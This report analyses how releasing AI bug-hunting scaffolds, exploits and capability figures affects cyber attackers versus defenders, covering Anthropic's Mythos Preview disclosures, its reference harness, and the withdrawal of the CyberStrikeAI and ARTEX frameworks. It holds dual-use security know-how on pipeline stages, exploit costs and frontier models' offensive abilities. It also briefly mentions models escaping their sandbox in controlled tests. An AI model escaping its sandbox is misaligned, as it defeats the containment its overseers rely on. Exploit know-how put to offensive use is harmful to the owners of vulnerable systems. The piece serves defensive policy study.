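| Before publication, with faster fixing | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| After publication, with faster fixing | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 32 |
| After, at the break-even point | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.9 | about 19 |

Exposure doubles even though the share of bugs that defenders find grows eightfold and the share that attackers find grows only two and a half times. If defenders fix in time only half of the bugs they find, exposure rises even if they find every bug. If they fix 90 per cent in time, exposure is unchanged when they find about 69 per cent of the bugs. With these values for the attackers' share, publication can reduce exposure only if defenders fix in time more than roughly 61 per cent of the bugs they find.

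The result depends heavily on how much attackers gain from publication. Suppose the method is so simple that publishing it raises the share of vulnerabilities attackers find only from 2 to 2.2 per cent, while the defenders' share still rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Exposure then falls from 19.5 to 17.6, even if defenders fix only half of what they find. So if attackers would have had the method anyway, publishing it is worthwhile even when defenders are slow to fix vulnerabilities.

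Publishing a method does harm if it improves everyone's search equally. If publication doubles both shares, to 4 and 10 per cent, exposure rises from 19.5 to 38, because the defenders' share was so small that doubling it adds little protection. Defenders therefore benefit mainly when publication persuades new people to search, and much less when it gives a better tool to those already searching. It therefore matters that so few defenders have reported running other people's scaffolds.

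Some of what the model leaves out favours publication. It covers only one round of searching, but a fixed bug stays fixed. If both sides search the remaining bugs again each round, with the shares in the first two rows and no new code, publication leaves more bugs exposed for four rounds and fewer from the fifth onwards, because defenders are using up the supply. This roughly matches the transition that Carlini and colleagues predict. In the programs that worry Guido, new bugs replace the old ones, so the improvement may never come. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If everyone with the same tool finds the same bugs first, defenders fix more of the bugs that attackers find. Complete overlap would reduce exposure after publication from 40 to 25 when f is 0.5, and to 5 when f is 0.9.

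Other omissions make publication look better than it is. Patches reveal the bugs they fix, so a defender's discovery can endanger users who haven't updated, even if no attacker would otherwise have found the bug. The model also assumes that every fix is a good one. And it treats all bugs alike, although a flaw in a widely used web server matters more than hundreds in obscure programs, and many of the bugs that attackers find are of no use to them. Nobody has measured a, d or f for a real publication, so the example helps show which of them matters most, but not whether defenders or attackers benefit more.

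### A game with a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over time instead of a single round. An AI company first chooses whether to release a new model to everyone at once, to defenders some weeks early, or to nobody. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three vulnerabilities, each taking one action a week for 48 weeks. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take another nine weeks to install it, based on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

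Each action's chance of success depends on the model. The researchers could not measure these chances, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They then used game theory to find each player's best strategy. The company chooses the release that has the best outcome after accounting for the downsides of delay.

When both sides always have the same model, better models barely help the defender. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare improves only from −13.79 to −13.22, on a scale where a week of attacks on wholly unpatched systems lowers welfare by 1.

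If a step has a chance κ of succeeding in a given week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the expected time for a series of steps is the sum of these times. When both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker is estimated to have a working exploit after about 7 weeks and the defender to ship a patch after about 10. If the attacker uses Opus 4.6 instead, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so the defender ships first. Better models do not shorten the nine weeks that users take to install the patch.

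A head start for defenders helps considerably. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. The best head start is 24 weeks for two vulnerabilities. Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' abilities and found that giving defenders some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models.

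The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The 24-week figure depends on abilities supplied by AI personas and on a penalty for delay that the researchers picked from the range in which the decision was interesting. The game also has a single defender who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. But the main mechanism, that defenders need to start earlier because they have more steps to complete, is simple and plausible.

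Publishing a method to everyone at once resembles giving both sides the new model. A gated release could in principle give defenders a head start, but less reliably than it does for a model. A company can keep a closed model on its own servers, and an attacker can't reconstruct it from a description, whereas a scaffold is text that partners can copy and outsiders can reinvent. If a competent programmer can rebuild the scaffold in a few days, gating it won't give defenders a head start of 24 weeks.

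What a publisher includes may matter more than when it publishes. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the chances of successfully testing and writing patches affect the outcome more than any of the attacker's abilities. They don't extend this result to scaffolds, but a method that speeds up patching and does little for exploitation should help defenders even if everyone gets it on the same day.

### Can AI repair what it can attack?

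That conclusion depends on AI agents being able to write patches that work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), which shares two authors with the game-theory paper, tests whether they can. The researchers gave agents five software environments with flaws that had no public description or fix, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. In some runs the agent had to write an exploit, and in others a repair that stopped the attack without breaking the program. Fixed tests scored the results between 0 and 1.

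Seven combinations of model and scaffold attempted both attack and repair. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. The gap was widest in an environment where attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08, and in two others no repair scored above zero. Attack and repair were scored differently, so a higher attack score doesn't necessarily mean that attacking is easier. The researchers also chose the software based on their own expertise, and five environments are too few to represent software in general. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent that can attack a program can also repair it.

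The same researchers ran three systems on 209 memory bugs that were already public. One comparison approximates what happens when a user puts a new model into an old scaffold. With GPT-5.3-Codex in the open-source agent OpenCode, attacks succeeded on 161 bugs and repairs on 175. With GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold, attacks succeeded on 201 and repairs on 178, a gain of 40 attacks but only 3 repairs. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and an attack counted as successful if it triggered the flaw, which is well short of an intrusion. If this pattern is common, a scaffold that helps attackers and defenders about equally when it is released will come to favour attackers as users put newer models into it.

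Part of the study varied what the agents were told, which is closer to varying the method. Hints about the flaw's location raised the average repair score in three of the five environments. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, hints improved one of nine repairs and left the other eight unchanged, while attacks improved in one case, got worse in two and stayed the same in four. Giving agents a structured procedure for reviewing their own repairs beat a general instruction to review them in one case out of nine. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the earlier finding that written security instructions added nothing to Codex on web applications, and they give little support to the idea that a page of good advice greatly improves either attack or defence.

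The most worrying results are about repairs that seemed to work. After defending agents had changed the software and the original exploit had stopped working, the researchers tried other exploits. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 checks. Some checks took place before the agent had finished its work, so the failure rate for finished patches could be lower. In a separate contest, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, the attacker also won a round if the patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail.

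In the worked example, f should therefore count only the fixes that survive a second attack, which makes it lower than any tally of released patches. A published method could raise f by including a stage that attacks each patch before release. This stage would be among the most useful parts of the method for defenders, but it would have to be good at writing exploits, so publishing it would also give attackers a tool for getting past patches.

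## How do AI companies and tool makers decide which methods to release?

Publishers are much more consistent about bugs than about methods. Most withhold the details of an unpatched bug and cite a disclosure policy. Many give no reason for releasing or withholding a scaffold. Those who give a reason tend to mention helping defenders or improving a product, and seldom discuss what an attacker could do with the scaffold.

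### Anthropic's decisions in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it decided separately about the model, the bugs and the method.

Mythos Preview's developer limited the model to selected partners. Cheng and colleagues say the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons. They were most concerned that it could turn a bug into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete attack.

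Anthropic also withheld the details of unpatched bugs, which made up more than 99 per cent of its findings at the time. Carlini and colleagues thought publishing those details would be "irresponsible". In some cases they didn't name the software either. They acknowledged that some of their claims would be hard to check, and published hash commitments to compensate.

Anthropic published the method by describing its scaffold, but did not explain why it thought this was safe. Two plausible reasons are that the scaffold was too simple to be worth hiding and that almost nobody outside Anthropic could run it with the model that made it so productive. The second reason stopped applying within months, when GLM-5.3 became available to download.

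### Are exploits for old bugs harmless?

Anthropic wanted to show how sophisticated Mythos Preview's exploits were, but the best ones attacked unpatched software, so it had the model write exploits for known Linux bugs and explained two of them in detail. Carlini and colleagues did not believe explaining them posed additional risk, because both bugs had been patched for over a year. They added that the exploits work only if the attacker has a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

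This reasoning is sound for most computers. Each patch had already revealed its bug to anyone who examined it, and a year is long enough for a well-run organisation to install it. But on a machine that never updates, an exploit works as well a year after the patch as it did on the day of release.

Such machines are common. In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days have historically done the most harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch. They mention industrial control systems, medical devices and other connected equipment, which may have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. Several of the researchers also worked on the April post.

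Whether the walkthroughs made those machines less safe depends on what attackers could have done without them. In the June study, researchers gave several Claude models 21 recent security patches for the Windows kernel, without its source code, and asked for exploits that would give an ordinary user full control. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. It also wrote exploits for eight of 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first in just under an hour. An attacker with a model like that would save little by reading Anthropic's explanations of old Linux exploits, one of which had cost under $1,000 to produce.

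In April, however, hardly any attackers had such a model. The best publicly available model in the June study, Opus 4.8, wrote two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards turned off. A careful explanation of a working exploit could have saved days or weeks for a moderately skilled attacker using an ordinary model. The claim of "no additional risk" was therefore too strong in April, though it has become more accurate as better models have spread.

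The added risk was probably still small, mainly because of the kind of bug Anthropic chose. Both exploits help someone who can already run programs on a machine gain full control of it, but they don't give an outsider access to a device such as a hospital's infusion pump. For people who never update, the choice of bug gives more protection than the year's wait does.

Delaying publication also doesn't stop readers from reusing the techniques. One walkthrough explains how Mythos Preview got around a Linux defence that had blocked the obvious approach, and a reader might apply the same reasoning to a different bug. Some of the techniques were already standard among specialists, so it is hard to tell how much publishing them adds to the risk.

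Anthropic did not apply the one-year standard to everything in the post. Carlini and colleagues also explain an exploit for a FreeBSD flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of certain file servers over the network. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2026, so its patch was probably no more than about three months old. This exploit is far more dangerous than the two for Linux, but they gave no separate reason for including it. They could have pointed out that another company had already shown an exploit for the same flaw. They also promised to publish the reports and exploits behind their hash commitments once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting each bug. Anthropic therefore used the one-year standard to choose two safe examples and does not seem to treat it as a general rule.

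Xiao and colleagues disclosed less in the June study. They published success rates, times, costs and a description of their test set-up, but no exploit walkthroughs, and did not explain the omission. Their figures suggest how long to delay publication. Under Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically reaches 90 per cent of a fleet's devices in seven days, and devices must restart by day 11. Waiting about 45 days after a patch, which was Anthropic's normal policy at the time, gives those devices ample time to update, but does little to protect a factory that installs patches only during an annual maintenance shutdown.

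### The Defending Code Reference Harness

A month and a half after the Mythos Preview post, Anthropic went further and created a public repository with a working scaffold. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) contains skills for interactive use and an automatic pipeline, which is set up to find memory errors in C and C++ code. The pipeline has seven stages:

1. Build: the software compiles the target program with a tool that detects memory errors.
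2. Recon: an agent reads the code and divides it into areas to search separately.
3. Find: several agents work in parallel, each in its own container, until an input crashes the program three times out of three.
4. Verify: another agent, which sees only the proof of concept, reproduces the crash in a fresh container.
5. Dedupe: an agent compares the crash with bugs already reported.
6. Report: an agent analyses how an attacker could reach and use the flaw, and how serious it is.
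7. Patch: one agent writes a fix, and another checks that the program still works and the crash is gone.

In the last stage, a new search agent also tries to get around the fix. Many AI-written patches need this kind of check because a second exploit often succeeds after the first has stopped working. The pipeline analyses how an attacker might use a bug but has no separate stage for writing a full exploit. That makes it much less useful to an intruder than ARTEX, although anyone with a capable model could try to develop the proof of concept into a full exploit.

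The pipeline runs unfamiliar code, so it will not start outside gVisor, software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on, unless the user explicitly overrides this requirement. It also blocks the agents' network traffic, except to Claude. These measures protect the user from the program under test and from the agents' mistakes, but they do not stop a user from searching someone else's code for vulnerabilities.

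Anthropic designed the scaffold for Claude. The pipeline needs a Claude login, and the documentation links to a page on the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work. But a programmer can change both the login and the network rule, and somebody has done so. Trendshift lists a public version that runs primarily on OpenAI's Codex. No technical barrier in the published code could reliably prevent this. A law-abiding company would have to read the repository's custom licence, but a criminal would ignore it. In practice, the safeguards depend on which model a user connects.

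Anthropic describes the repository as "not maintained" and does not accept contributions, which explains why it merged no improvements this autumn. Releasing the code this way takes little work and keeps Anthropic from making it steadily more powerful for everyone, but defenders have to fix problems themselves or rely on a stranger's version. Anthropic also warns that the scaffold won't work on every codebase without changes, and that for many of its partners, sorting and patching bugs is now harder than finding them. It suggests that a team take about two weeks to go from a first scan to regular automatic scans.

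The stated reason for offering such tools is to help defenders keep up. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* says attackers already use frontier AI and offers the company's open-source tools to all security teams, while access to Mythos Preview remains limited. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, since the scaffold brings in users for Claude and the documentation advertises a paid alternative, Claude Security. Anthropic does not explain there why this scaffold is open to anyone when similar material goes only to vetted customers.

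### Google, OpenAI and independent researchers

Other publishers have made quite different choices about which methods to release. Some of the independent releases appear in a running list by ndurner (2026), who follows AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

| Publisher | Released | Held back | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Naptime and Big Sleep | The agent's design, test scores and extracts from its runs | The code | None given |
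| Google, Mantis Skills | Skills for a whole security review | Its internal agents | None given |
| OpenAI, Aardvark, later Codex Security | The stages and headline results, then a public command-line tool | The models, and at first the agent | To test and refine the agent with partners |
| XBOW | A benchmark and accounts of individual finds | The agent, which it sells | None given |
| Sean Heelan | Prompts and results of repeated runs | Little of the method | – |
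| Calif | An exploit for a patched flaw, with prompts | Little of the method | – |
| Least Authority | Audit findings | Its toolkit | None given, but it may release the toolkit later |

In June 2024, Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, described Naptime, an agent that could browse source code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking. A few months later its successor, Big Sleep, found a flaw in the database SQLite, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. Google's posts on the two systems included parts of the agents' reasoning and enough detail for a skilled reader to build something similar, but Google did not release the code. Mantis Skills gives ordinary defenders more to work with than either post, because they can load it into an agent they already have.

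Google has also been more open than Anthropic about which products have unpatched bugs. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a bug, which product it affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. Big Sleep joined the trial. Google withheld technical details until later. Anthropic's public ledger leaves out the project's name until the disclosure period ends. Google's approach gives users and companies that build on the product an early warning, but attackers also learn where to search. That hint was of modest use in 2025, when searching a large product required scarce experts, but it is more useful to an attacker who can run a thousand agents on the product overnight.

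OpenAI announced its agent Aardvark in October 2025 as a private beta, open only to invited partners. It renamed the agent Codex Security in 2026, and Trendshift now lists a public command-line tool and developer kit under that name, with about 14,600 stars, nearly twice as many as Anthropic's scaffold. Because OpenAI had presented the beta as a way to improve the agent's accuracy and workflow, the later public release doesn't show that OpenAI had decided the method was safe. OpenAI can still refuse requests and close accounts when people use the tool with its models.

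Individual researchers have often released more than the large companies. In May 2025 Sean Heelan described how OpenAI's o3 model had found an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code. He gave the model only prompts and selected source code, with no scaffold, and published the prompts. He also reported that in a test on a flaw he already knew about, o3 found it in only eight of 100 runs. Failure rates like this help defenders estimate how many runs to pay for and how many false reports to expect. Heelan wrote that vulnerability researchers should start paying attention to such models, but didn't discuss whether the prompts might help attackers. He hadn't tested whether his system prompt improved the results, so withholding it may not have protected much.

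The security company Calif took more risk. In spring 2026 it published a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic later described, along with the prompts it had used with Claude. FreeBSD had issued its public warning only days earlier, and many servers were probably still vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit this flaw. The prompts included some of that guidance, which a less experienced reader would find the hardest part to supply.

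XBOW and Least Authority have a commercial reason to be careful, since a security company that gives away its tools may lose customers. Least Authority used its toolkit with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to audit parts of the cryptocurrency Zcash and found six high-severity bugs, along with many duplicates and false positives. Keeping the toolkit private did not stop others from finding serious bugs in the same software. Soon after the audit, according to ndurner, a different researcher used the newer Opus 4.8 to find a critical Zcash flaw that would have let someone counterfeit coins.

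Withholding methods also does less to protect the public when hobbyists publish their own. Trendshift lists Claude-BugHunter, a collection of 85 skills for bug hunting and for testing organisations' security from the outside. It includes patterns taken from 681 disclosed reports and has about 34,600 stars, more than four times as many as Anthropic's scaffold. Stars don't measure use, and nobody has shown that an agent works better with these skills than without them. Still, a company that withholds a similar collection today is probably protecting its business more than the public.

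### How ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, tried to reverse an earlier release, whereas the publishers discussed so far could still change their minds about what to release next.

CyberStrikeAI is an agentic offensive framework that appeared in late 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* links its original developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, to organisations connected with China's Ministry of State Security. The evidence is that Ed1s0nZ shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for the ministry, and briefly listed an award from a vulnerability database that the ministry oversees. This is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the state commissioned the tool or directed anyone to use it.

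ThreatBook announced that it had bought CyberStrikeAI on 30 September 2026, according to ThreatBook's *News Releases*. The framework then had more than 6,600 stars, and ThreatBook claimed that users had deployed it in over 2,300 networks. The company said it would keep the open-source version available and add an enterprise edition, Veloso (2026) reported in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*.

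Evidence of misuse accumulated over the following weeks. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered one campaign in October. In November the security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, in which intruders broke in, used CyberStrikeAI and then took over whole networks. The framework's documentation told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test, but this did not stop these attackers.

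The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet provider. The intruder was searching subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. The intruder placed hidden controls on three more servers within 13 minutes, and repeatedly changed accounts, tools and routes when something failed. Microsoft connected the attack to the CyberStrikeAI framework because the server that the victim's machines contacted also hosted the framework's console. Microsoft could not tell which steps the AI had carried out and which the operator had.

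On 26 November, eight weeks after the purchase, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version. It said attackers around the world were using AI tools like this one to strike at a speed and scale that had recently been unimaginable. It permanently removed the code from GitHub and told users to question the safety of any copies. ThreatBook replaced it with a closed edition that has more features and is offered only to "verified enterprises". The stated reason is believable, since the attacks were real and government agencies had begun issuing warnings. But ThreatBook also gained commercially by removing a free competitor to its own product.

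The removal came too late to take the code out of circulation. GitHub users had already copied it to their own accounts more than 1,300 times, and some independent copies were still online afterwards, The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports. Anyone who had downloaded the program could also keep running it.

It is too early to measure the effect on attacks, but the earlier withdrawal of ARTEX is discouraging. Its developer removed the original repository on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and 24 November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. An English translation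 went up on GitHub on the day of the removal and had more than 6,900 copies by late November. Cox's *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026) reported on 23 November that the framework was still free.

These figures don't show that the removal caused the growth. News of successful attacks was spreading in the same weeks, and the translation let people who couldn't read Chinese use ARTEX. The count also includes many researchers and legitimate testers, and lists a console again whenever its address changes. Even so, the removal clearly didn't stop the spread, though there is no way to tell whether it slowed it.

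Attackers can also switch tools. By the start of December, the group that attacked the internet provider had replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX on the same server. It may have switched before ThreatBook's announcement, so the withdrawal wasn't necessarily the reason. Still, the switch suggests that even recalling every copy of one framework would leave a determined attacker with others.

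Withdrawing a framework still has some value, because it ends the official updates and the most casual users may not bother to find a copy. But it also hurts honest users, who lose the version they had reason to trust and must either pay or run a stranger's code. Criminals care less about where their software comes from. A developer who might want to recall a framework later should therefore decide whether to release it before anyone else has a copy.

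### Options between full release and silence

The publisher of a new scaffold has several choices short of releasing everything, and each makes the method less useful to some defenders.

Describing the stages without releasing the code is the least burdensome restriction, and Anthropic chose it in April. Skilled readers need a few days to rebuild a simple scaffold, or several weeks for one as elaborate as Cloudflare's. A small project with nobody to do that work gets almost nothing from the description. If Cloudflare is right that the real value is in the prompts, the description also leaves out the most valuable part. Attackers face the same obstacles, which deter beginners more than experienced groups.

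Delaying publication is less useful for a method than for a bug, because a method cannot be patched, but the author can use the time to search the most important software first and report the bugs. Attackers who later try the method on the same programs will then find fewer unfixed bugs, but only if maintainers can handle the reports. Patches are known for about 12 per cent of Anthropic's reports, so a publisher who waited until most bugs were fixed might wait a very long time. Meanwhile, other defenders could not use the method on their private code, which the publisher cannot search for them.

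A gated release can give defenders the complete method, or a restricted model, while keeping it from most attackers. The best evidence for gating comes from a model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 271 hidden bugs in its April release of Firefox, more than 20 times its monthly average. Few other projects would do as well, because Mozilla has a professional security team and automatic updates. Gating favours organisations like Mozilla because a publisher can verify them easily and they can use the method. A volunteer in a small project may never hear of the programme or may fail its checks. A chosen partner could also leak the code, which would leave the publisher in the same position as ThreatBook.

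A publisher could release only the defensive stages, which remove duplicates, judge severity and write patches, and keep the search stages private. This would suit maintainers with long backlogs. Defenders who haven't found their bugs yet would need another tool, though plain coding agents already find many. Some stages are hard to classify as defensive. A stage that confirms a bug by crashing the program also produces a proof of concept, and a stage that tests a patch has to attack it. Leaving out these stages would remove much of the protection against false reports and bad fixes. A sensible compromise is to publish both, but leave out anything that turns a crash into a full exploit or runs against live systems. Anthropic's reference scaffold comes close to this, although it also includes the search stages.

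Full release helps the most defenders, including those a publisher would never think to invite. Visa and Capital One chose it for their scaffolds. Full release is reasonable for a tool that reads source code and drafts fixes, especially when similar tools are already public. It is much harder to justify for a framework that breaks into live systems, as the history of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX suggests.

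Saying nothing about a method hurts defenders the most, because they can't use it, check whether its results are real, or learn that attackers may soon be able to do the same. Silence makes the most sense when a method is both new and hard to reinvent, which seems true of hardly any of the scaffolds described so far. Even then, the developer can warn defenders about what has become possible and report the bugs without explaining how it found them.

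## What do developers reveal about a model's hacking ability, and can it be checked?

Developers who keep a method private usually still publish a capability report, with figures for how well a model can hack. The report may be a blog post or part of a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) writes that Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from its sandbox in controlled tests. Attackers can also read such claims, and defenders need to know how far to believe them.

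### What attackers can learn from the figures

Benchmark scores help an attacker choose a model. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI compared four models on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a public set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | Who could use it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | Selected partners |
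| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | The public, with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | The public, with safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | Anyone who downloaded it |

GLM-5.2 comes last on both tests. But CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't switch off. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten exploit-writing tasks, a result that a criminal would probably find more useful than the scores.

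Attackers can learn from counts of bugs and exploits which tasks are worth attempting with a model. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did better at attacks that start from an existing account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to take full control. Carlini and colleagues reported the failures along with the successes, which is good research practice but also helps attackers decide which attacks not to spend money on.

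Prices are easier to misread. Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Someone who saw only the second figure might think that $50 buys a serious flaw in an operating system famous for its security. In fact it buys one attempt. If each run costs c and has a chance p of finding the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is c/p. With one success in a thousand runs at about $20 each, that is

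$20 ÷ (1/1,000) = $20,000.

Even this is a rough estimate, because one success in a thousand runs is statistically compatible with a true chance from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. That puts the expected cost between roughly $3,600 and $800,000. The runs also weren't equally promising, because each agent concentrated on a different file. The $50 figure makes sense only to someone who already knows where the flaw is, as readers did once Carlini and colleagues had published its location.

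The $20,000 would also have bought an attacker little more than a way to crash machines. That is all the 27-year-old flaw does, and it was the most critical one that Anthropic found in OpenBSD. On FreeBSD, the same scaffold needed several hours to produce an exploit that takes complete control of certain file servers, so a criminal comparing the two would choose FreeBSD.

Readers can estimate costs that nobody advertised. In dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a commenter used results from the UK's AISI to estimate that taking over a simulated corporate network with Mythos Preview cost about $10,000.

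Estimates of how much human time a model saves suggest which experts an attacker could do without. Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that professional penetration testers said would have taken them weeks.

These figures are what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and the danger depends on who can act on them. Criminals could do little with the prices in April, when only selected partners could run Mythos Preview, but the prices became more useful as downloadable models improved. Still, anyone with a downloaded model can find out what it does well by spending a few hundred dollars on experiments. The figures probably matter most to people with money and bad intentions who had not thought AI worth trying.

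### Why publish the figures anyway?

One reason to publish measurements is that maintainers can easily ignore a warning without figures. Carlini and colleagues advise software distributors to release fixes outside their usual schedule, and users to install security updates urgently. Both are expensive and annoying. If a security team knows how quickly a model can turn a patch into an exploit, it has evidence to show whoever controls the budget.

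Governments also use the figures. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, cites Anthropic's internal assessments alongside independent ones and urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk. The US government also has its own evidence. Mythos found vulnerabilities in its classified systems, though it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026).

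A company that restricts a model also owes an explanation to everyone it leaves out. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations have early access to Anthropic's model. The essay accepts that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly, but objects that a private company is deciding alone whose infrastructure gets defended first. It proposes structured access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. Without published figures, outsiders could hardly judge whether the restriction did more good than harm.

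But the same figures also advertise the model. A developer attracts customers and investors by appearing to have the most powerful system, and calling it too dangerous to release is flattering publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and the human role was unclear. Anthropic partly clarifies the human role in its post, saying that the model found almost all of the bugs without human help after the first prompt, but that researchers worked with it to make some of the browser exploits more severe.

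Partners who had used Anthropic's Mythos model were poorly placed to help outsiders check its hacking ability. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that confidentiality agreements, which the partners had initially requested, limited what they could share until Anthropic revised its policy.

Exaggerating a model's hacking ability would do harm even if nobody misused the model. It could draw attackers to AI tools, and it could lead defenders to spend money on finding bugs when they most needed people to write patches.

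### How a hash commitment works

The hash commitments that Anthropic published in April, when most of its evidence consisted of unpatched bugs, work as follows:

1. Anthropic saves a report or an exploit as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string.
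3. It publishes the string and keeps the file secret while the maintainers work on a fix.
4. After the disclosure period, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run that file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string from step 3.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, so publishing the string doesn't expose the bug. It also isn't feasible to construct two different files that give the same string, so Anthropic can't quietly replace a weak report with a better one.

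A match therefore proves that Anthropic had this exact file by the time outsiders first saw the string, but not that the bug is real or severe. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Opening the commitment would expose an empty file, but a file can also confidently describe a bug that doesn't exist, and somebody has to test the software to find out.

The April post contains 15 commitments, including ones for two attacks on web browsers, a bug in the software that separates customers' virtual machines, and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic had opened none of them by July. It had allowed itself up to 135 days after reporting each bug, so the deadline for any bug reported by the day of the post was 20 August at the latest. Anthropic promised to replace each commitment with a link to the document, so readers can check its progress.

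Anthropic has disclosed more through its separate public ledger, which held 7,349 commitments on 2 November. By then it had revealed the findings behind at least 90 of them, including the FreeBSD flaw and a critical bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Some of these findings resemble bugs in the April post. But the ledger's strings come from different files than the April post's, so revealing the file behind a ledger entry does not verify an April commitment, even if both concern the same bug.

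Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026), an opened entry, shows how little a match can establish. It describes a medium-severity flaw in Unicorn, a program that imitates computer processors. Mythos Preview found the flaw by reading the code, and nobody had triggered it by running the program when Anthropic sealed the report. The sealed document contains a short description but no code location, reproduction steps or proof of concept. The hash proves that this description existed. There is better evidence for the flaw itself, since the security firm Trail of Bits judged it real and a patch came out in August.

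The Unicorn entry in Anthropic's ledger has a commitment date of 9 April, but the ledger first appeared on 22 May, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic explains that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. The only date that can be verified independently is when someone outside the company saw or archived the hash.

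A dishonest developer could also commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only those that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rules make this harder by requiring it to keep every string and mark the commitments it withdraws. A withdrawal doesn't always mean the bug was imaginary, because Anthropic also withdraws a commitment when the bug was already known or when editing the report changed its hash.

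### Do the counts hold up?

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, was unimpressed by the early ledger. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) noted that Anthropic had claimed thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities but that the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings. Anthropic had not revealed ten others that were past the 90-day deadline. The ledger also omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only bug in the April announcement with a public catalogue number. Anthropic launched the ledger in May and did not update it for more than three months.

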